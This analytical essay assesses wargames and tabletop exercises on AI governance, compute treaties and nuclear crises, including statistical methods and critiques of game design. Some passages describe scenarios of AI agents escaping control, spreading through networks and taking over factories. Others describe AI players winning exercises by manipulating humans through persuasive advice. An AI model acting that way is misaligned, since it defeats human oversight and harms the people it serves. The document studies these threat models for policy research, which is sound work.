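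The scenario gives China's effort in dollars, but a facilitator could easily convert it into compute. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, half of the $200 billion would buy 3.2 million chips. At the speed per chip used for the two-state game, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI cap, in 13 minutes and 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a day. Export controls and slower Chinese chips would greatly reduce the total speed, but even at a tenth of it, 10²⁶ FLOP would take only nine days. Participants who saw these figures might have asked where so many chips would come from and whether satellites could see the power stations, and both questions would have helped them judge whether the 12-month claim was credible.

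An entente is also easy to recommend when nobody can turn it down. A participant could propose one without saying what China would get in return or how each side would check on the other. The next step would be to take the committee's recommendation to a second group playing the Chinese leadership and bring its reply back in turn two.

### *Robot Insurgency*: an attack with no known author

*Robot Insurgency* opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. The committee doesn't know who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, it learns that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls. They are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories.

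RAND ran the scenario four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. The groups were very different.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

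Only 17 of the 50 participants had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last session. In the third session, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. All four groups still spent much of their time on who had carried out the attack. The script left out the answer, so any group would have asked, which makes this shared focus less impressive. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between sessions, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem.

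What the participants said about the possible culprits is more informative:

- If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, for example against Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before it spread.

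The government can't mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. A wrong guess in the first week would turn the most important partner into an enemy. The possibility of further attacks made this worse. Participants said that not knowing what would come next pushed them towards more aggressive action.

Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A compute treaty would help governments locate the data centres they need to isolate. The register in the MIRI draft would list every sizeable cluster in every member state.

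A direct channel to Beijing, like the one Bessent described in November 2026, would help in working out who was to blame. The committee in RAND's exercise could recommend using such a channel, but no one played the Chinese government, so no one could reply. Even a reply would be hard to trust, since a guilty government and an innocent one would both deny responsibility.

Many participants doubted that the United States could respond effectively once rogue agents had spread so widely. They wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems quickly, which might require help from the companies that employ most of the experts. According to Smith and colleagues, they also wanted backup systems for infrastructure, secure communications and a plan written in advance. These are sensible requests, but the scenario was designed to make participants feel unprepared. The research team chose to focus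 on loss of control, so the sessions can't show how likely that is.

RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy or national security, then added others who had shown an interest in AI or whom earlier invitees recommended. This method brings in knowledgeable people, but they probably take the subject more seriously than the average cabinet does. In a real crisis, some members of the committee would be hearing about rogue AI agents for the first time.

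### Pandemics, European cabinets and a wider audience

The series also includes a scenario called *Cyber Surprise* and a larger set of sessions about biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

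Participants debated whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely. They also disagreed about whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. A compute treaty restricts models regardless of who uses them, so a participant who would rather watch particular laboratories and terrorist groups has little reason to support a general cap.

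Participants most wanted better surveillance for new diseases and earlier warning, much as NTI had recommended after its 2021 pandemic exercise. The two exercises only weakly support each other, because a scenario that begins with an undetected outbreak makes people want to detect outbreaks. The preference is more useful to a policymaker if participants had to choose between surveillance and something else they valued, as they would with a fixed budget.

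RAND's European branch has used the method abroad with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet in a crisis caused by AI. The Dutch session is particularly relevant to compute treaties, since a Dutch cabinet would have to decide whether ASML could keep selling its machines. But each cabinet met alone. If the organisers had linked the three, ministers might have discovered that a measure they were counting on needed the agreement of a neighbouring government with different plans.

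### When a rival can strike first

The players in *Intelligence Rising* who attacked the leader of the race were making a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The newsletter Import AI discusses a RAND paper on this danger, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and says in short that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

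A simple calculation shows why belief matters so much. Let *q* be the chance that the rival wins the race if left alone, *L* the loss that its victory would cause, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it. An attack then looks worthwhile to a leader who cares only about expected losses if

cost of attacking < *s* × *q* × *L*

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *s* is 0.6 and the leader estimates *L* at 100. Attacking looks worthwhile if it costs less than 30. A leader who thinks advanced AI is overrated, and estimates *L* at 20, would attack only if the cost were below 6. The first leader would accept five times the cost, although both face the same rival with the same data centres.

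An exercise that teaches officials to take AGI seriously could therefore make them more willing to support a treaty or more willing to attack. A treaty affects the other terms. Inspections can lower *q* by showing that the rival isn't close to winning, and so make an attack less attractive. But the MIRI draft permits strikes on data centres as a last resort, and a public register of their locations could raise *s* for a state that had decided to strike without permission.

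A Day After session can ask participants whether they would recommend an attack, but they have to imagine how the other side would respond. A live opponent could spread its computers over more sites, offer reassurance, or strike first because it fears being struck. When both sides know this, a defensive precaution can look like preparation for war. A committee advising one president will discover this only if someone happens to think of it.

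The three exercises and the written scenario differ as follows.

| Format | Players | Adjudication | Compute | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | Usually four teams, playing governments and firms | Technology tree, dice and the facilitator's judgement | A resource that teams collect and spend | Teams negotiate their own agreements and can secretly break them |
| AI Futures exercise | People playing governments, companies and AI systems | Mostly the facilitator's judgement | Part of the developing story | Players can negotiate a slowdown |
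| *AI 2040: Plan A* | None, since the authors write every move | The authors' judgement | Limited as part of a managed slowdown | A verified deal between the United States and China is the centre of the plan |
| Day After AGI | Ten to 16 people advising one government | A script, which continues whatever they advise | Background to the crisis | Participants can recommend cooperation, but no rival is present to accept or refuse |

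## The case for games as experiments

RAND ran *Robot Insurgency* four times, with different kinds of participants and small changes to the scenario each time. If the last group had been much keener than the first to work with China, nobody could have told whether the cause was the participants, the scenario changes or chance. Some researchers think games can help identify such causes if organisers run them as experiments.

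In *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) proposed using cheap online games to collect large datasets on how people behave, so that other researchers could repeat the work. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) accept that a single session can be useful for teaching or exploring ideas, but object that people often treat it as analysis. Watching a group of former officials play can show what a president would want to know in a crisis, but one game can't show that a new weapon makes war more likely, because there is no game without the weapon to compare it with.

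Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, also want political scientists to use games, mainly for their "ecological validity", or how closely behaviour in a test resembles behaviour in life. Players spend hours in a scenario, argue with each other and face the results of their choices, and some may be real officials. Few surveys offer any of this. Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors recommend games for explaining why things happen but are wary of using them for prediction.

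Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks they undersell the method. She argues that if repeated games show that one thing causes another, researchers should be able to say something about what will probably happen when the cause is present. But she also cautions that players may not think as leaders would if millions of lives depended on them, and that a finding from one scenario may not hold in another.

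### Control, chance and repetition

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more inspections make states less likely to cheat on a compute treaty. The researcher could run the two-state game many times, with one inspection a year in some games and three in others, keeping every other rule the same. The games with one inspection a year are the control group, and those with three are the treatment group.

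The researcher should assign players to groups by coin toss. If the researcher gave three inspections to the people who signed up first, and those people were also the keenest on arms control, the effects of their enthusiasm would look like effects of the inspections. Random assignment stops the groups from differing systematically, though they may still differ by chance.

In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) add that organisers should record play automatically where possible and avoid hinting at the behaviour they expect. A human facilitator makes both harder. A facilitator who hoped to show that export bans are dangerous, for example, could rule that a ban had terrible consequences. Tecott warns that adjudicators sometimes steer a game where they want it to go without admitting it. Fixed rules remove this problem, but they also prevent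 the unexpected moves that made free-form games useful for exploration.

### How many games are enough

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose that players would keep a treaty in 40% of games with one inspection a year and in 60% of games with three. The number of games needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

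Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95 games in each group and 190 in total.

Ten games in each group would be nearly useless, because about a quarter of the time the group with the lower true rate would keep at least as many treaties as the other. Smaller effects take many more games to detect. Telling 45% from 55% would take about 390 games in each group.

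Few organisers of AI exercises could run 190 games. The developers of *Intelligence Rising* reviewed 43 games from 2020 to 2024, and at that pace 190 would take about two decades. A researcher who wants hundreds of games needs short ones, with simple rules and players who are easy to find.

### SIGNAL, a nuclear game without a referee

SIGNAL, built by researchers at Berkeley, Sandia National Laboratories and other American institutions, is such a game. Three players lead Green, Purple and Orange, imaginary countries on a map of hexagons. The designers made the map as unlike the real world as they could, because even a superficial resemblance to real countries had changed how people played in early tests. Players compete over five rounds to build infrastructure, control resources and avoid losing their own territory. Each round has three phases:

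1. **Signalling.** Players negotiate and place up to 12 tokens on hexagons where they may act. They also lay up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is for building, conventional force or nuclear force, but not the exact action. A token can be a bluff, but laying a card costs money even if the player never uses it.
2. **Action.** Players take turns to use a card on a hexagon that they have marked with a token.
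3. **Upkeep.** The players' income, food supplies and scores are updated, automatically in the online version.

Players can agree to whatever they like, including arms-control deals, but no rule makes them keep their word. They have made and broken alliances and asked each other to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Green and Purple had nuclear weapons, while Orange got extra resources instead. In the control games, all nuclear weapons were high-yield and permanently destroyed six hexagons each. In the treatment games, Green and Purple also had two "tailored" weapons: a low-yield one that destroyed a single hexagon, and one that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Strategists have argued about weapons like these since the 1950s. Some think they prevent war because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use them. Others fear that leaders will be more willing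 to use them.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 games, 209 with only high-yield weapons and 216 with both high-yield and tailored weapons. Their figures imply that at least one player used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games in each group. With this many games, the true effect of adding tailored weapons could plausibly be anything from lowering that share by about 8 percentage points to raising it by about 9. A large effect in this game is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

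Everyone knew that the game would end after the fifth round, so players could attack in that round without fear of revenge. In about one game in ten, they used nuclear weapons only in the final round. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, the rates of nuclear use were about 61% without the tailored weapons and 66% with them, a difference that could still be due to chance. The two-state game has the same flaw because it ends after the third year, so a player who leaves the treaty that year faces no consequences. An experimenter could fix this by rolling a die each year to decide whether play continues.

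The comparison between the two groups is more informative than either rate alone. The 73% does not mean that nuclear war is likely. The designers gave players no norm against nuclear weapons and set their in-game price close to that of other weapons, because a heavy penalty would have biased the behaviour they wanted to study. Likewise, if a compute-treaty experiment found a large difference in treaty survival between inspection regimes, that would be worth taking seriously, but a 60% survival rate would not mean that a real treaty had a 60% chance of surviving.

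### The same question in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people on the same question. Respondents advised a leader through a dispute over a military base, a cyberattack from an unknown source and a nuclear threat. About a third of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with nearly two thirds of those who also had tailored weapons. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

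The survey made nuclear weapons easier to choose because respondents could recommend as many options as they liked and no rival retaliated. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A policymaker who saw only the survey would have more reason to worry about small nuclear weapons than one who saw only the game. Reddie and Goldblum say their research gives some support to the view that such weapons make nuclear use more likely, but nearly all of that support comes from the survey.

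Asking officials whether they would cheat on a compute treaty may be misleading, because their answers might change if cheating had consequences for them and the other side could respond.

### Strangers online and senior officials

SIGNAL's players came from a Berkeley laboratory, Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small paid tasks) and other volunteers. Few were over 50. Critics doubt that such people can stand in for a president's advisers.

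Reddie and Goldblum compared games with more or fewer players who had a degree, knew about nuclear issues or had worked in national security. They found negligible differences in nuclear use, and cite research by Joshua Kertzer that found little evidence of gaps between elites and the public. This is encouraging for cheap experiments, but a person with some security experience who signs up for an online game is still very different from a cabinet minister. Reddie and Goldblum did find that women were less likely to use nuclear weapons first, but they tested many characteristics in several ways, and a few such results will appear by chance.

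*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) drew on more experienced players. Its 580 participants formed 115 teams in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Just over half were professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first scenario a neighbour had seized a disputed region, and in the second it had invaded.

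The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. The team had a secret way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system by cyberattack (an "exploit"), was vulnerable to such an attack itself, both, or neither. The table shows the share of teams that chose to use nuclear weapons after the invasion.

| | Own system secure | Own system vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Has an exploit** | 21% | 11% |
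| **Has no exploit** | 0% | 0% |

The teams that used nuclear weapons all had an exploit, and Schneider and her co-authors blame overconfidence. Many vulnerable teams said the weakness had restrained them. Most scholars had expected vulnerability to be the main danger, because a leader who might lose control of the nuclear arsenal has a reason to use it early. Vulnerable teams did sometimes create a different danger by letting junior commanders or automatic systems launch the weapons.

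The average group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21% is only about six teams and the exact percentages are uncertain. The result still raises the question of whether a state under a compute treaty would also take greater risks if it thought it could secretly disable its rival's data centres.

Only 9% of all the teams used nuclear weapons after the invasion, compared with 73% of SIGNAL games. The games were too different to show whether the professionals were more restrained. SIGNAL's players competed for points against live rivals for five rounds. Schneider and colleagues gave their teams no opponent and asked them only to write a plan. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to put officials and members of the public into the same game.

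### Language models in the players' seats

Officials have little time to play games, and even paid volunteers get tired. A language model can play all night for little money, so researchers have begun to ask whether it can replace human players.

In Stanford's *AI Gone Awry*, run between August 2023 and November 2024, players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities faced a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and had to decide how to use a new AI tool (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024, archive record for *AI GONE AWRY Game*). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of teams simulated by language models. The two groups' choices were broadly similar but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies.

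The researchers also described the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths," but this made no significant difference to the results. A real team of pacifists would surely have acted differently from a team of sociopaths. If such descriptions don't change a model's behavior, a researcher can't use the model to learn how a cautious Chinese cabinet would respond to a reckless American one.

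Hogan and Brennen (2024) got the opposite result in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. They used *Snow Globe*, a program in which models write their own moves and another part of the program describes what happens. In their game, the leaders of two imaginary countries quarrelled over a province. Each leader was either a "dove", who wanted to avoid war no matter what, or a "hawk", who would protect the national interest even if that meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 games with two doves, four of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks.

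The difference between two doves and two hawks is too large to be due to chance. Its meaning is less clear, because the hawks' instructions explicitly mentioned starting a war. The runs show that the models could follow a strong hint, which is a useful check on the program but not a discovery about politics. Hogan and Brennen advise against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

Developers have replaced the 2024 models several times since, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models play. The sensitivity to wording is still a reason for caution. Researchers who use models should write the same scenario in several ways and report how much the results change.

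### Models playing themselves

Newer work often addresses a different question, such as how AI models themselves behave in a crisis. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) observes frontier models, the most advanced available, making the decisions in simulated nuclear crises, and describes their reasoning as sophisticated. Earlier researchers had mostly theorised about how AI would reason under such pressure or asked people how they would react to an enemy that used it.

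If governments may one day take advice from AI in a crisis, the models' own behaviour matters and they are the right subjects to study. Treating them as substitutes for human leaders would be a much bigger step, because a model can reason well and still value things differently from a person. Payne has argued elsewhere that machines lack the bodies and emotions that shape human judgement in war, for better and for worse.

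A 2026 simulation of the race to advanced AI mixes the two questions. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that made them. Each turn represents a year, and each company chooses up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying compute, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of three models check the moves, score the companies and update the world. The developers ran it dozens of times, for three turns each.

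Runs in which the companies exchanged messages ended with higher scores for the world's prosperity, but models awarded those scores, and the companies in this version always told the truth about their actions. Scoring also strongly affected play, as the models bought compute and invested when the developers gave more weight to resources, and held back when good conduct counted for more. Events such as a breakthrough in AI safety or a partial nationalisation of compute also seemed to change the companies' strategies, though the developers say they need more and longer runs to be sure.

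The simulation limits the world's total compute, but the program enforces the limit automatically, so no company can break it. The available actions don't include international agreements. The developers have suggested adding agreements with compliance checks, which would make the simulation much more like an experiment on compute treaties.

### Why a thousand runs can be worth ten

Suppose a researcher has one model play both sides of a compute treaty a thousand times, and the treaty survives in 900 games. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. That margin applies only to this model with these instructions, and it doesn't measure how far the model differs from the people it is supposed to represent.

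All thousand players have the same training and therefore the same habits. If the model tends to compromise, it will do so across the games, and repeating them will make the researcher more confident in a wrong conclusion. Interviewing one diplomat a thousand times would have the same problem, even if the diplomat's answers varied a little from day to day.

Statisticians use a simple formula for results that resemble one another:

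effective number of results = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *ρ* measures how much more alike results from one source are than results from different sources. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if all results from one source are the same. If *ρ* is only 0.1, a thousand runs are worth about ten independent ones, and so are a million. Nobody knows the right value for a treaty game, but the researcher could estimate it by having many different models and people play.

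There are signs that such shared habits exist. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the same program by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In a trial session, the team gave participants AI assistants with personalities based on a survey of what each person wanted, and was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. The small model that powered them often favoured diplomacy even when its assigned personality did not, though a larger model did this less. The team thinks its survey and the way it set up the personalities probably also contributed to the similarity.

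Using several models helps, although companies train them on much of the same text, so they may share some habits. A safer use of automated games is to test the rules before people play. A thousand runs could show that one strategy always wins or that players never reach the inspection phase, and the designer could then fix the problem.

### An experiment on a compute treaty

No published experiment appears to have tested a compute treaty by these methods. The closest human studies are probably laboratory experiments in which a group tries to stay on the safe side of a shared threshold. Researchers could start with the two-state game and vary three things.

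| What varies | Two versions | What the researcher would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | One or three | Whether players cheat less when they are more likely to be caught |
| Compute cap | 10²⁴ or 10²³ FLOP | Whether players are less willing to sign or keep a stricter cap |
| Number of states | Two or five | Whether agreements are harder to reach and keep in a larger group |

These choices produce eight combinations. With 24 games of each, the researcher would have 192 games and could compare the 96 with one inspection to the 96 with three, which is just enough to tell a 40% rate from a 60% one. The same games could be used for the other two comparisons. Half the games would have two players and half would have five, so the experiment would need 672 people. That is feasible for an online game, since SIGNAL had 1,275 players across 425 games.

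It would take about four times as many games to find out whether the three factors affect one another, for instance whether extra inspections help five states more than they help two. Researchers would probably have to start with the factor they cared about most.

The researchers would also have to choose what to count as success. In the two-state game, one inspection finds a hidden cluster half the time, and three find it seven times out of eight. Each discovery can end the treaty. More inspections could therefore make players cheat less and still cause more treaties to collapse, while a treaty with few inspections could last for years because nobody noticed that both sides were breaking it. If the researchers recorded only whether the treaty survived, fewer inspections would look better. They would need to record secret violations as well, and decide before the first game how to weigh them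 against a collapse.

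## The objection that a game returns its designer's assumptions

An experiment can show how people behave under a set of rules, but the designer chooses the rules. In a compute-treaty game, the designer decides how likely a catastrophe is, how much the winner of the race gains and how often inspectors catch cheats. Sceptics say that these decisions settle most of the result before play begins. A designer who expects AI to kill everyone will penalise racing heavily, and the players will conclude that racing is a mistake. A designer who expects AI to be safe could use the same board to teach that racing is sensible.

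### One number, two lessons

Suppose a state must either join a treaty or race. If it joins and the treaty holds, it gets 40 points. If it joins and the rival cheats without being caught, it gets nothing. If it races, it has an even chance of winning the prize and otherwise gets 10 points, but everyone scores zero if an AI escapes control. Let *h* be the chance that the treaty holds, *c* the chance of a catastrophe in a race, and *P* the prize. The expected scores are

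joining = 40 × *h*

racing = (1 − *c*) × (0.5 × *P* + 0.5 × 10)

| What the designer assumes | Joining | Racing | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.9, *c* = 0.4, *P* = 100 | 36 | 33 | Join |
| The same, but *c* = 0.3 | 36 | 38.5 | Race |
| The same, but *P* = 115 | 36 | 37.5 | Race |
| The same, but *h* = 0.8 | 32 | 33 | Race |

Lowering the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points is enough to turn a game that favours treaties into one that favours racing. Yudkowsky's and LeCun's estimates of that chance differ by far more than that, and a designer can pick any value between them without obvious error.

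Running more games would not help, because if a hundred groups played with the second row's numbers and all of them raced, they would show only that they understood the scoring. In an exercise without scores, the same assumptions are harder to spot because the facilitator applies them without writing them down.

### Levine's complaint and Schelling's answer

RAND's staff had this argument in 1964. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated the value of crisis games in drafts they circulated by internal mail. Levine later republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the issues were still relevant.

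The first of Levine's three main worries was that playing through a scenario makes it feel likely. Players remember the crisis they played through more vividly than they imagine the many others that could have happened. Someone who has spent half a day watching an AI take over the world may well leave thinking a takeover is more probable, although nothing in the game is evidence about its probability.

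Levine also objected that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The scenario departs from real events, and the players differ from the leaders they represent. He thought these distortions together made games a poor source even of hypotheses.

Finally, he warned that if a report's wording allows someone to mistake a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion, someone probably will. "Humanity lost in the simulation" is an example of such wording.

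Schelling replied that a real game has at least two groups making decisions, and no group knows everything the others know or have decided. This produces bluffs, threats and misunderstandings that one person, or one team working together, can't produce. He compared the designer to someone who draws a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist can't stop seeing the face, so has to show the picture to somebody else to find out how hard it is to spot. People who draft a treaty have the same problem judging whether a clause is clear.

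Schelling made the point more precisely in a 1987 essay, which *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. Games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet dare to propose, but he accepted that neither benefit yields insight that ordinary analysis couldn't reach. He argued that the one thing analysts can't do is list what would never occur to them, whereas an opponent can supply those ideas.

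Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by suggesting that a designer could start from current news and add only future equipment, since quarrels such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He admitted that this was imperfect but knew of no better method. His answer works less well for AI, because people disagree about what the future equipment will be.

Levine and Schelling were largely defending different claims. Levine was right that a game can't show how likely an outcome is, and Schelling was right that it can show people a possibility they had missed. But Schelling's defence applies only to games with a live opponent. That excludes the AI Governance Strategy Builder, which has one player, and RAND's Day After sessions, where everyone advises the same president.

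There is also some evidence that games can contradict their organisers' expectations. A veteran of early crisis games told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy to push players to the brink of nuclear war. His first game was meant to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because the organisers believed that a war would turn nuclear very quickly. After many games, hardly anything had happened there. Bloomfield's umpires met the same reluctance to escalate in 1960, but they made both sides' positions worse until fighting broke out. A facilitator who is set on a particular ending can override the players in this way.

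### What Rubel thinks a wargame can establish

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) gives the most careful account of what separates sound games from unsound ones. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College at the time, warns that amateurs and con artists can stage large, expensive games that look successful but are worthless.

Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can suggest possibilities and likely causes and effects, but someone then has to judge whether they hold outside the game. He draws on John Hanley, who ranked problems by how much is unknown about them. A navy hunting a submarine may not know where it is, but can calculate the odds for each patch of sea. In a war, people often don't know which factors matter, let alone the odds. Hanley thought games suited such loosely structured problems, and Rubel adds that the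 answers they produce are just as loosely structured.

Rubel then separates two kinds of adjudication. In a "rigidly assessed" game, the players' decisions and the rules alone determine the result. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can treat the game as artificial history and trace the outcome back to its causes. In a "freely assessed" game, umpires decide what happens. They may first decide what situation the sponsor needs next and then invent the events that lead to it. He thinks such games can expose a flaw in a plan but can't show "who would win".

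In most AI exercises, umpires decide outcomes by judgment rather than by fixed rules. By Rubel's standard, a policymaker should ignore the report that the AIs won and give more weight to how they got the chance to win, for example because a company hid a theft from its government.

Fixed rules have problems too, because they can let luck decide the outcome. In one class at the college, a small fleet crushed a much larger one because the smaller fleet's player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, which happens about three times in ten thousand. The loser complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The same complaint applies to North's victory in the two-state game, where a die roll with even odds decided whether North won or everyone lost.

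Rubel's best example of a circular result comes from the college's Global War Game of 2000. The scenario put American commanders on the brink of a war in which only very fast decisions would prevent catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. This let the commanders strike first, and they won a crushing victory. The official report praised the speed that computer networks had given them. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the unrealistic leadership made that conclusion invalid. The directors had excluded the possibility that slow political decisions would cancel out the speed of the networks.

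### When the cautious government changes

The AI Futures Project has produced an unusually clear pair of results. A participant in two of its tabletop exercises described them in 2026.

In the first, the organisers wrote the American government as far more competent and more worried about AI than they expect it to be. The government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

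The second session was called "Optimal China". This time the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it found American dominance of AI as unacceptable as human extinction. The AI companies, the Europeans and the other players behaved as the participants expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If it proposes a pause and China refuses, it can return to a race it will probably win, though at some risk of losing control of the AI. China would therefore accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China could not even get partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. A worried China cannot make the same threat. Even if it leads on safety research and puts everything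 it has into catching up on chips, it has nothing to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't fear AI.

This theory is plausible, and treaty advocates should take it seriously, but the scenario partly determined the first result. A competent American government that wants a pause above all else is likely to get one, especially when the facilitator shares the organisers' view of American power. Players who believed that Brazil would stand up to Washington might have negotiated differently.

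The way China was played may also have contributed to the second result. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed much harder for a deal early on, and said he would like to try again. The scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, so a slow start was hard to recover from.

The comparison can't show that the change of government caused the different outcome, because other things changed too. The AI player draws the AI's goals at random from a range that includes hostile and friendly ones. The AI in the second session sought power within some ethical limits, but the account doesn't describe the AI's goals in the first. The players were probably different too, although confidentiality rules prevented the participant from naming them. Chance alone could also explain the results. If each version had a 50% chance of ending well, two sessions would end differently half the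 time.

The organisers could test the theory about bargaining power by keeping China as the worried government but giving it America's chips and allies. If the pause then succeeded over many sessions, bargaining power would be the explanation. If it kept failing, the cause would be something else in how people play the two governments. The organisers would also need sessions in which both governments are worried and sessions in which neither is.

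Rubel recommended much the same approach for studying enemy leaders. A designer would write down what the leaders want and how power is divided among them, have umpires rule strictly within that description, and repeat the game with different leaders. He thought such games might indicate, for example, how an offensive affects the enemy's willingness to negotiate, and that repeating them would at least be educational.

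### Rulings made in a hurry

A facilitator in a free-form exercise may have to decide within a minute whether a cyberattack works, what the markets do and how a frightened public reacts. With no time to look anything up, the facilitator relies on existing beliefs. One person who had played both *The Endgame* and an AI Futures exercise wanted to trust that the game responded accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt it was limited by how little time the game master had to make decisions. The player found the short game, which took an hour and a half, about as instructive as the long one, which took more than six hours.

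In "Optimal China", the AIs' persuasiveness made a takeover possible early on. Everyone who mattered needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs exploited every quarrel between humans. Someone in the room had set that level of persuasiveness, perhaps without noticing that it was a choice. The participant who reported on the game wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in tabletop exercises. If they are less persuasive, a main route to the AIs' victory becomes much harder.

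A facilitator can limit the effect of their own assumptions by writing down the odds of success, with a reason, before rolling a die. People who were not at the game could later review the list and say which odds they would have changed. If the errors mostly favour one side, the facilitator has a bias that would not be visible in any single ruling.

### Worried players and eager racers

People who spend a day playing a game about AI catastrophe have usually thought about the subject before. The designer who wanted to build a larger version of *The Endgame* expected that many players might come from the AI safety movement. RAND also invited people who had already shown an interest in AI. Such players may agree to a pause more readily than a real cabinet would. Whoever plays the AI may also attempt a takeover because everyone present expects one.

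*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the magazine *Dissent*, made a similar charge against Schelling. It argued that his experiments assumed what he needed to prove, because his subjects all came from similar cultures. People who share a culture may understand each other's hints, but that is little evidence that Washington and Moscow would.

Repetition can make the problem worse. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up in different games. But the same senior experts were invited repeatedly and kept making the same comments, so counting those comments measured how often the experts had attended.

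Experts and members of the public sometimes play alike, as they did in SIGNAL, but comparing players by experience doesn't show whether their beliefs affect how they play. An organiser could test this by giving half the seats to people who think fears of superintelligence are overblown. If these sceptics also agreed to a pause, the result would be much more convincing.

Other games push players the opposite way by presenting the situation as a race. Both teams in Paris wanted to reach artificial general intelligence first. Abecassis called his board game *Race to AGI*. The two-state game gives 20 points to the state with the better system and none for a treaty that lasts. People generally try to win the game they are playing, so researchers should expect players not to cooperate when the rules reward coming first.

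The designer who wanted to expand *The Endgame* saw part of this problem, writing that having only two states perhaps presupposes a conflict between them. A version without victory conditions seemed more scientific, but the designer decided that players would need something to win. The plan also made the AI players nearly unstoppable once their systems reached a certain level, because the designer thought an even contest would be boring and unrealistic. Superintelligence may work that way, but losing to it in the game would show players only that the designer thinks so.

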